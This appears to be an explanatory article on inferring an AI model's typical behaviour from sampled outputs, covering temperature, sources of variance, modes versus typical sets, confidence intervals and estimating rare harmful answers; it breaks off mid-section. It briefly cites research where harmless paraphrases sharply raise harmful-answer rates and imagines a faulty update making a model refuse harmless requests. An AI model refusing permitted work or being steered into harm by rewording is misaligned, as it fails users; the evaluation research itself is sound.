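# Defining typical or natural behaviour for AI models from sampled outputs

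## What an evaluator samples when testing a model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The same model can give different answers to the same question and behave quite differently from one question to the next. Yet people who test models at AI companies, universities and government institutes routinely describe what a model "typically", "normally" or "by default" does. They base these descriptions on sampling, which means they run the model some number of times, read or score the outputs, and generalise. The meaning of such a generalisation depends on how a model produces text.

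### From probabilities to text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters (Anthropic, *Glossary*). A model assigns every token a probability of coming next, based on the text so far, which is called the context. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", that word joins the context and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" at 0.77 and "your" at 0.17. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the text.

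The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model's output distribution gives the probability of every possible output to a given prompt under fixed sampling settings. Each answer the model produces is one sample from this distribution. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so evaluators can't list them all and instead learn about the distribution by sampling.

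Temperature is the best known of the sampling settings. The network first gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $u_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature increases the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them. In the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 each of the four words has a probability close to 0.25. As the temperature approaches 0, the program takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain random sampling produces strange sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that they come up fairly often. Operators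 therefore choose a setting in between, and their choice changes the distribution that an evaluator samples.

The sampled behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places in the model's context before the conversation. The textbook cites a 1,700-word system prompt for a Claude model that includes, among much else, an instruction to answer very simple questions concisely and complex ones thoroughly. An evaluator who samples that product and reports that the model "is typically brief on easy questions" is measuring, at least in part, the effect of that instruction. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes the familiar "assistant voice" to defaults such as low temperature and long, cautious system prompts, none of which he regards as intrinsic to the model. He concludes that evaluators should test and describe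 the whole deployed configuration.

### Where the variation comes from

Two outputs can differ for several reasons, and an evaluator who lumps the reasons together will misread the result. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, splits the variance of a measured quantity $Y$ (say, the number of brands an answer mentions) like this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{tok}} + \sigma^2_{P} + \sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{V,T} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}$$

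The terms stand for token sampling, rewording of the prompt, differences between models, model version and date, and interactions among these (for example, a change of language may affect one model more than another). There is no term for a change of task, because the audit keeps the meaning of the question fixed. An evaluator who wants to make general claims about a model has to add one.

Repeated samples from one prompt are the easiest source to overlook, since most users see one answer and move on. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, sampled many replies to a request for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Most of the characters were named Elara. Someone who read only one biography would have taken the name for an arbitrary choice. Reif and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people writing prompts made the opposite mistake and treated a single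 result as typical. They stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted had appeared once, or gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't remove this source of variation in practice, though it should in theory. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. The outputs varied because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of addition. That order depends on how many requests the server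 handles in one batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When Horace He rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Most of these differences are in wording, which may not matter to an evaluator. In a small test of two older models, reported in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the fraction was 0.24 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.57 when the runs also included versions with synonyms and small rephrasings. At temperature 0.7, the fractions were 0.99 and 1.00. By that measure, nearly every answer at temperature 0.7 is new and the model has no usual behaviour, so evaluators count categories of behaviour (refused, complied, asked a question back) instead of exact strings.

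Whether rewording a prompt matters depends on which behaviour the evaluator is counting. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Paraphrasing alone could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million, and one of its paraphrases had an estimated probability of 0.19. That was the highest of the 25, so it doesn't show how large the change usually is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that, across 42 models, answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, which fell only slightly, to 0.781, for answers to different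 paraphrases of it. The two results are compatible because the similarity score compares the general meaning of ordinary answers, which can stay much the same while a rare kind of answer becomes a thousand times more frequent. For right and wrong answers, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends treating correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings, since a stable average can hide individual questions on which the model switches between right and wrong answers.

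In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much outputs varied with the prompt, the model and repeated draws. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 different prompts and sampling each model 100 times per prompt. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated draws for 11%; the rest came from particular models reacting differently to particular prompts. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4%, the model for 51% and repeated draws for 34%. How much the prompt mattered therefore depended on which property was measured. The shares also depend on the ten prompts chosen, which ranged from one with a few typing errors to one with an instruction to adopt a creative persona.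 Ten near-identical prompts would presumably have accounted for less of the variance.

Changing the task or context does more than reword the prompt, because it gives the model a different question or setting. Differences in context can build up within one conversation, since each output becomes part of the context for the next. An agent's context also includes the results of its actions, so an agent that happens to open the wrong file early on has a different context from then on. Two complete runs (rollouts) that began identically can therefore end very differently.

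Finally, the system behind a model's name may change. Further training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so a sample that spans an update mixes two models. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that this drift looks like noise in a snapshot but is systematic, so more draws will not average it away. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also traces differences in responses to the batch size and to the number and version of the processors. This happens above all in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the response. The product around a model can also override its answers. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, whose official app also runs filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive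 topics. An evaluator who samples the app and one who runs the weights locally are testing different systems, even though both will label their results "DeepSeek-R1".

### The rate an evaluator usually wants

Most claims about typical behaviour involve, somewhere, a rate. For a behaviour $b$, such as refusing a request or flattering the user:

$$R(b) = \sum_{x} D(x)\, P(b \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, meaning everything in the context, including the system prompt. $P(b \mid x)$ is the probability that an output to that prompt shows the behaviour, which is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over the outputs $y$ that show it. Angell and colleagues define this quantity for harmful outputs, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines it for behaviours in general. To decide whether an output shows the behaviour, evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that labels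 the outputs of the first. $D$ is the prompt distribution, and $D(x)$ is the weight it gives to prompt $x$, with the weights adding up to 1. The sum $R(b)$ is the probability that the behaviour appears when one draws a prompt from $D$ and an output from the model.

The model and its sampling settings determine $P$, but someone has to choose $D$, for example by weighting prompts according to how often users send them, or by writing a list of test questions and counting each one equally. Suppose a model advises the user to consult a professional in 90% of its answers to medical questions and 5% of its answers to programming questions. If one prompt in ten is medical and the rest are about programming, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If eight in ten are medical, the rate for the same model is 73%.

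The error bars on a published rate also omit some sources of variance. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, follows earlier work in separating three sources: the selection of test items, differences between runs, and the prompt format or scoring method. Its intervals cover only the first, and they assume that its 225 short scenarios are a representative sample of some wider domain. Such intervals are reasonable to report, but a reader who thinks they also cover rewording will be overconfident.

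### Can do and tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do, so a claim about what a model typically does is about propensity. If a model writes a working computer virus in 2 of 100 samples, it has the capability despite the 98 failures. (On a multiple-choice test the failures would matter, because two successes could be luck.) Its measured propensity is 2% for the prompts and settings used. Failure is weaker evidence about capability than success, because a model may have a capability without showing it on a given day or prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having the capability competence and displaying it successfully performance. Evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and propensity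 is measured more crudely, mostly with simple averages. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a proper formal model and tries to supply one.

### Four readings of "typically cautious"

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is typically cautious. She may mean that a cautious answer is the most probable kind of answer to a given prompt. This can be true while most answers are incautious: if 40% of draws are cautious, and the others divide equally among three distinct kinds of recklessness, caution still comes first. (If she means the single most probable text, the trouble is greater, because that text may look unlike nearly everything the model produces; information theory's notion of a typical set deals with this.)

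Or she may mean an average rate, $R(b)$, where $b$ is caution. She then needs to state the prompt distribution, because a hospital and a software firm could sample the same model on different prompts and reasonably disagree about how cautious it is.

She may also mean that the model is cautious by default, when no instruction or context calls for anything else. A high average rate of caution doesn't establish this, since the caution may come from instructions in the system prompt. It is also unclear what having no context would mean for a program that always responds to some context. Biologists have a similar difficulty because organisms always develop in some environment. They describe a genotype by its norm of reaction, which is the whole mapping from environments to traits.

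Or she may mean that caution is normal or natural for the model, so that a reckless answer is a lapse or something a user forced out of it. This is a stronger claim than the others because it sorts outputs into proper ones and deviations, which frequency alone does not obviously do. If a faulty update made a model refuse half of all harmless requests, its developers would consider the refusals a malfunction even though they were common.

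## The most typical answer to a single prompt

Even with the prompt and sampling settings fixed, it isn't obvious which output is the most typical. The mode is the single output with the highest probability. The mean is an average over all outputs, weighted by probability, and it requires first turning the texts into numbers, for instance by counting words or scoring caution from 0 to 10. The typical set is a large collection of outputs that each have about the probability expected of a random draw and that together account for nearly all the probability. These are much the same when a prompt has one short, dominant answer, but they can differ completely for long outputs.

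### The coin example

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, since changing any head to a tail divides the probability by nine. But its probability is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so it would turn up roughly once in 38,000 attempts. About 97% of attempts would give between 84 and 96 heads, close to the average of 90.

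Any particular sequence with 90 heads is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one with all heads, so getting 90 heads in some order is much more probable than getting all heads.

Information theory describes this with surprisal, which for an outcome of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average surprisal is the entropy, $H$. For this coin:

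$$H = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per toss}$$

The asymptotic equipartition property is a theorem about long sequences. If $n$ is large, then with high probability a sequence of $n$ independent tosses has

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 P(\text{sequence}) \approx H$$

The sequences that satisfy this make up the typical set. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial on data compression, gives their number as approximately $2^{nH}$. With 100 tosses, that is roughly $10^{14}$ out of $10^{30}$ possible sequences. All heads is too probable to be in the typical set, because its surprisal is 0.15 bits per toss, well below 0.47.

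If we record only the number of heads, though, the most probable result is 90, so the mode is an ordinary result. The problem arises when we treat each exact sequence as a separate outcome, as we do when we look for a language model's most probable text.

### When the most probable text is empty

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before today's chatbots existed. Their models also assigned a probability to every possible output, and they usually looked for the most probable translation with an approximate search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search. The probability of a partial translation can only fall as the program adds words, so they could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences they tested, the most probable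 German translation under their model was the empty string.

An empty translation consists of a single token, the one that ends the output. If that token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the empty translation is more probable than a 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, because $0.7^{30}$ is about 1 in 44,000. Longer translations tend to be even less probable, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that for sentences of more than 40 tokens the empty translation was nearly always the most probable.

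They took this as evidence of a serious fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on the habit of looking for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. When the empty string turned up among the 1,000, it did so 1.2 times on average. The random translations matched human ones reasonably well in length and choice of words, while approximate search for the mode usually gave translations that were too short. For some sentences no translation stood out at all. When the Sinhala-to-English model worked on text unlike its training data, all 1,000 draws were different for 87.3% of the sentences. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode was "essentially arbitrary" and that critics should judge such a model by its whole distribution. (This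 didn't make random draws good translations. On average they scored worse than the results of the search.)

Even a model without faults can have a useless mode, as a thought experiment in *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learned this data perfectly would have a bad text as its mode unless that fraction were below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. A random sample from the model would still be bad only as often as the training examples are. If there were only 20 good abstracts, the bad texts would have to make up more than a third of the data before one of them became the mode. The mode is therefore least trustworthy for open-ended prompts, where evaluators most need help deciding what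 is typical.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model not trained to follow instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. All three models are small and old, and current chatbots may well do better, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on the model's size.

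The mode can also make a model look better than it is. In another of their examples, a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. Nearly every story contains around ten mistakes, but the most probable story contains none, just as the most probable sequence in the coin example contains no tails. An evaluator who looked only at the mode would report perfect spelling.

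### The typical set of a language model

The tosses of a coin are independent, whereas each token a language model produces depends on all the earlier ones. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of the equipartition theorem that allows for this. For an output $y$ of $N$ tokens, let $p_n$ be the distribution from which the program drew token $y_n$, and let $H(p_n)$ be the entropy of that distribution. Then compare:

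$$l(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2 p_n(y_n) \qquad\qquad h(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)$$

The log-perplexity $l(y)$ is the average surprisal of the tokens the program picked, and $h(y)$ is the average of the surprisals expected at each step. A picked token may be more or less surprising than expected, but the expected difference is zero whatever came before, so the differences average out over a long text. As the text's length $N$ grows, the probability that $l(y)$ and $h(y)$ differ by more than any fixed amount $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The typical set consists of the outputs for which $l(y)$ and $h(y)$ differ by less than $\epsilon$.

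Mudireddy and colleagues checked this on texts generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some more than 10,000 tokens long. The log-perplexity consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations above the expected value for Llama, which made it too surprising to be typical. A passage from *Alice in Wonderland* was too predictable, falling several standard deviations below, evidently because the model had memorised it. Even so, random sampling from Llama would almost never reproduce the whole passage. The model gives each correct next token a probability of about 99%, so a sample would be expected to diverge from the original after about 100 tokens.

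The theorem is less useful for describing behaviour than the name "typical set" suggests. Membership doesn't depend on quality, and some of the long texts in the experiments were repetitive or ungrammatical. Membership also depends little on how common a behaviour is. Suppose that once in 1,000 draws a model picks an unusual first token and then writes 1,000 tokens of reckless advice, with each later token about as predictable as usual. The first token adds 10 bits of surprisal, or 0.01 bits per token over the whole text. The output is therefore in the typical set, although the other 999 draws are very different. To find out whether recklessness is typical, an evaluator has to count reckless outputs.

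### Reading an answer at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 gives the greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step. People sometimes treat this as the model's real answer with the noise removed, but it needn't be the most probable text. Suppose "No." has probability 0.4 and three answers that begin with "It" have probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding starts with "It", which has a total probability of 0.6, and ends with an answer half as probable as "No." In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences. This helped when the most probable translation was empty, because greedy decoding never gave an empty one.

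The mode wouldn't be a representative answer either. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mode of a high-dimensional distribution "systematically atypical" and presents this as the problem with greedy decoding.

For an evaluator, the more practical problem is that temperature 0 hides less likely answers. If the choice between a cautious and a reckless answer depends on one token, and the cautious token has a probability of 0.6, then 40% of the answers at temperature 1 are reckless and none are at temperature 0. Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across a set of questions. At temperature 1 it gets 2/3 of them right on average. At temperature 0 it gets a question right whenever that probability is above 1/2, which is true of 3/4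 of the questions. *GYROval* reports the same shift in a true/false example by Miller, who strongly cautions against evaluating models at temperature 0.

The greedy answer is still useful. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) compares training methods that make a model's distribution more concentrated, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Comparing random draws would confuse this effect with real improvements in the model, but the greedy answer stays the same when the distribution merely becomes sharper. Temperature also matters little for some tasks. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing programs that build 3D objects, two of Google's Gemini 3 models did about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. At temperature 0, their outputs were nearly identical from run to run, but the reasoning that preceded them varied more.

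If an operator serves a model at temperature 0, users will see the greedy answer, so that is the right thing to measure about the product. It reveals less about the model itself, because training produces a distribution over continuations and, as Lin points out, no single "average answer".

### Grouping answers by meaning

Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together. The model answers "no" in one wording, with 20% probability, and "yes" in five different wordings, with 16% probability each. The most probable text is therefore "no", even though "yes" is the more probable meaning, at 80% in total.

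*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) computes entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning instead of exact texts. The method samples several answers to a question and groups two answers together if each implies the other, which a language model can check. In the medicine example, the entropy over texts is 2.58 bits, about the maximum for six outcomes, so the model looks almost completely undecided. The entropy over meanings is 0.72 bits, so most of the apparent indecision is about wording.

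Grouping answers by meaning fixes much of what is wrong with the mode, just as counting heads did for the coin, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Suppose two of the five "yes" answers are unconditional and the other three amount to "yes, if your doctor agrees". If all five count as "yes", the most probable meaning is "yes", at 80%. If the conditional answers form their own group, the most probable meaning is "yes, if your doctor agrees", at 48%, followed by an unconditional "yes" at 32%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model gives unqualified permission will report that it usually doesn't. The individual answers have the same probabilities in every case, and each grouping is reasonable for some purpose, though a pharmacist would presumably want the conditional answers kept separate.

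The choice is harder with longer texts. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar. She might count one kind of story if she compared the names and many if she compared the plots.

One can avoid drawing sharp boundaries by choosing the output that is most similar, on average, to all the others. Eikema and Aziz recommend this method, known as minimum Bayes risk decoding:

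$$y^* = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(y, y')$$

Here $u$ measures how similar two outputs are. In practice, one samples a few dozen outputs and compares every pair. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles nothing else in the sample. The mode is the special case in which $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, which is a strange measure of similarity for text. Choosing $u$ raises the grouping problem again. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) points out that different measures can select quite different outputs, and studies cases where plausible replies to one message vary in emotion, format, or purpose (such as asking a question or giving an answer).

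### When the answers split into camps

Sometimes there is no central answer. Suppose a model rates the acceptability of some action from 0 to 10, and gives a 2 in half of the draws and an 8 in the other half. The mean is 5, a rating the model never gives, so calling the model "typically neutral" would misdescribe every output. The same problem arises when a judge model scores helpfulness and the tested model refuses half the time and complies fully the other half. Its average score could match that of a model that always helps a little.

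Choosing the output most similar to the others doesn't reliably find the most typical answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* shows that when outputs fall into separate clusters, the chosen output may lie between them, where probability is low. A lukewarm answer can be chosen because it is moderately similar to the answers on both sides, even if the model gives it only once in 200 samples.

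*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) goes further by building answers that the model may never have given. When answers are sets of items, for example, it can combine the sampled sets into a new one that is closest to them on average. These constructed answers scored better than the alternatives it tested, including picking the best of the sampled answers. Combining answers makes sense if the aim is to be right, just as the average of several people's guesses at a weight is often closer than a typical guess. But a constructed answer is a poor description of the model, because someone who uses the model once will get one of its actual answers.

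An accurate description of a split distribution gives each kind of response and its share, such as "refuses in about half of draws and complies fully in the rest". An evaluator can write this only if she looked at the outputs, or at least at the spread of the scores, before averaging.

### How practitioners read many outputs at once

Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, most of them PhD students, about how they do this. They often sampled five to ten outputs and read them in a notebook or text file to get a sense of the distribution. One had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand in ChatGPT, hundreds of times, to look for rare behaviours. The researchers cared about the average output, the spread, where outputs diverged and the outliers, but they had no common way to define any of these for text. One called the process an "impression test". Several found a long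 block of outputs overwhelming.

The team then built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as one graph. Words or phrases that are similar enough share a node, and the graph branches where the outputs differ. The user can adjust the similarity threshold, which makes the choice of grouping visible. Merging has a problem much like that of the average answer, because a reader can follow the start of one output into the end of another and arrive at a sentence the model never wrote. GROVE therefore draws each output as its own continuous line.

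In three experiments, participants recruited from a crowdsourcing site compared the graph with a plain list. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph at judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse. They were more accurate with the list at answering detailed questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name was the most common (by about 6 points), and at spotting specific differences between two prompts (by 10 points). The participants played game designers and read short descriptions of monsters and places, so the results may not carry over to experts reading long agent transcripts.

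## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Once an evaluator has decided which outputs count as showing a behaviour, she can run the model, count those outputs and report a rate. She can run it only a limited number of times, so her rate will differ from the one unlimited runs would give, and she needs to know how far off it might be. Suppose for now that she has already chosen her prompts and their weights.

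### From a count to an interval

Say 100 of 500 rollouts show the behaviour, so the estimated rate $\hat{p}$ is 20%. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 16.5% to 23.5%. An evaluator who built such intervals over and over would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the width takes four times as many rollouts.

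*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score, which was rare for question-and-answer tests at the time. Miller treats a test's questions as randomly drawn from a much larger, hypothetical population of questions.

The formula works badly when few rollouts show the behaviour. If none of 50 does, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the estimate were certain. A common remedy is to add two imaginary cases and two imaginary non-cases before calculating. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this adjustment in its intervals. The interval for 0 out of 50 then runs from 0 to about 9%.

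### Running the same scenario several times

Evaluators often reach 500 rollouts by writing 100 scenarios and running each one 5 times. Runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than runs of 500 different scenarios. The within-scenario correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. It is 1 if all runs of a scenario come out the same way, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for $m$ runs per scenario:

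$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

With 5 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same prompt, the design effect is 3.4, so the 500 rollouts give about as much precision as 147 independent ones. At a 20% rate, this correction raises the standard error from 1.8 to 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 13.5% to 26.5%. If the developer had promised a rate of at most 15%, the corrected interval would not show whether the promise was kept, because it includes rates on both sides of 15%. The uncorrected interval lies entirely above 15% and would suggest that the developer had broken the promise.

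A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model, on a benchmark of programming tasks. Much weaker correlations also matter when groups are large. If an evaluator generates 25 prompts from each template, a correlation of only 0.1 within each template again gives a design effect of 3.4.

Miller gives a clustered standard error that uses the observed correlation within each group, so evaluators needn't guess it. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. When every scenario has the same number of runs, evaluators can use a simpler method: calculate each scenario's rate and treat the 100 rates as the data.

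The correction assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other scenarios like hers. If she only cares about these 100, the differences between them are no longer a source of error, and the standard error in the example falls to about 1.1 points. The same data therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour in these scenarios than in similar ones generally.

Some reports don't give enough information to make the correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses one in which a developer scored 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but counted the prompts that produced at least one bad response instead of counting the bad responses. The resulting rates can be very different. If each response has a 10% chance of being bad, about 41% of prompts will produce at least one bad response in five tries.

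### More scenarios or more runs

Miller splits the variance of an estimated rate into two parts. With $n$ scenarios and $K$ runs of each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is how much the scenarios' own rates differ from each other, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between runs of one scenario. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part, whereas extra scenarios reduce both. For a 20% rate and a correlation of 0.6, the results are:

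| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total rollouts | Worth in independent rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 313 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 147 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 32 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 164 | 3.1 |

Going from 5 to 50 runs of the same 100 scenarios takes ten times as much compute and barely improves the estimate. In Miller's example, the scenarios' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with running each scenario once, running it twice reduces the variance of the estimate by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs reduces it by more than two-thirds.

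If scenarios took no effort to produce, an evaluator who wanted only the overall rate would run each one once. But good scenarios take work to write and check, while another run takes only computing time. Repeated runs also let her distinguish a model that is reckless in a fifth of the runs of every scenario from one that is always reckless in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Both have the same overall rate, so they look identical with one run per scenario. When the behaviour comes down to a single token, such as a choice between A and B, Miller suggests reading its probability directly from the model, which removes the variation between runs.

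To compare two models, evaluators should give both the same scenarios and analyse the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. In Miller's example, where scores are evenly spread and the correlation between the models is 0.5, this method gives a third less variance than comparing the two averages. Even so, an evaluator would need about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points.

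### Behaviour too rare to show up

Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 independent samples and finds no cases of the behaviour. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. Her 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly $3/n$ for any large number of samples $n$. This result is still compatible with 30,000 cases in 10 million conversations. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, she would need about 3 million samples without a case.

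Clustering raises the upper bound. If the 1,000 samples came from 200 scenarios run 5 times each, with a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same scenario, the bound would be roughly 1%. She couldn't estimate that correlation from her data, because the behaviour never occurred in it.

Direct sampling always has this limit. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that it also affects OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates rates on prompts resembling real use. Angell and colleagues measured how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to several models, and at temperature 0 Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4 the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. (These are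 shares of requests, not of answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is more likely than not to count.)

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each answer a weight to undo the alteration:

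$$\hat{P}(b \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the unsafe version's output distribution, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give some harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a case. The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also involves producing many severe failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may itself be dangerous.

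Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To study excessively long answers, for example, they keep the prompts that produced the longest answers, generate variations that produce answers at least as long, and then raise the length threshold. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next threshold, the probability of passing four thresholds is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of tokens from an artificial random process, so they say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common such answers are in deployment.

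### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tested yet. It starts from $P(b \mid x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ produces the behaviour, which an evaluator can estimate even when a single sample would almost certainly look fine. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are much higher than others, and a deployment with more prompts will include higher ones. The method turns each probability into a score:

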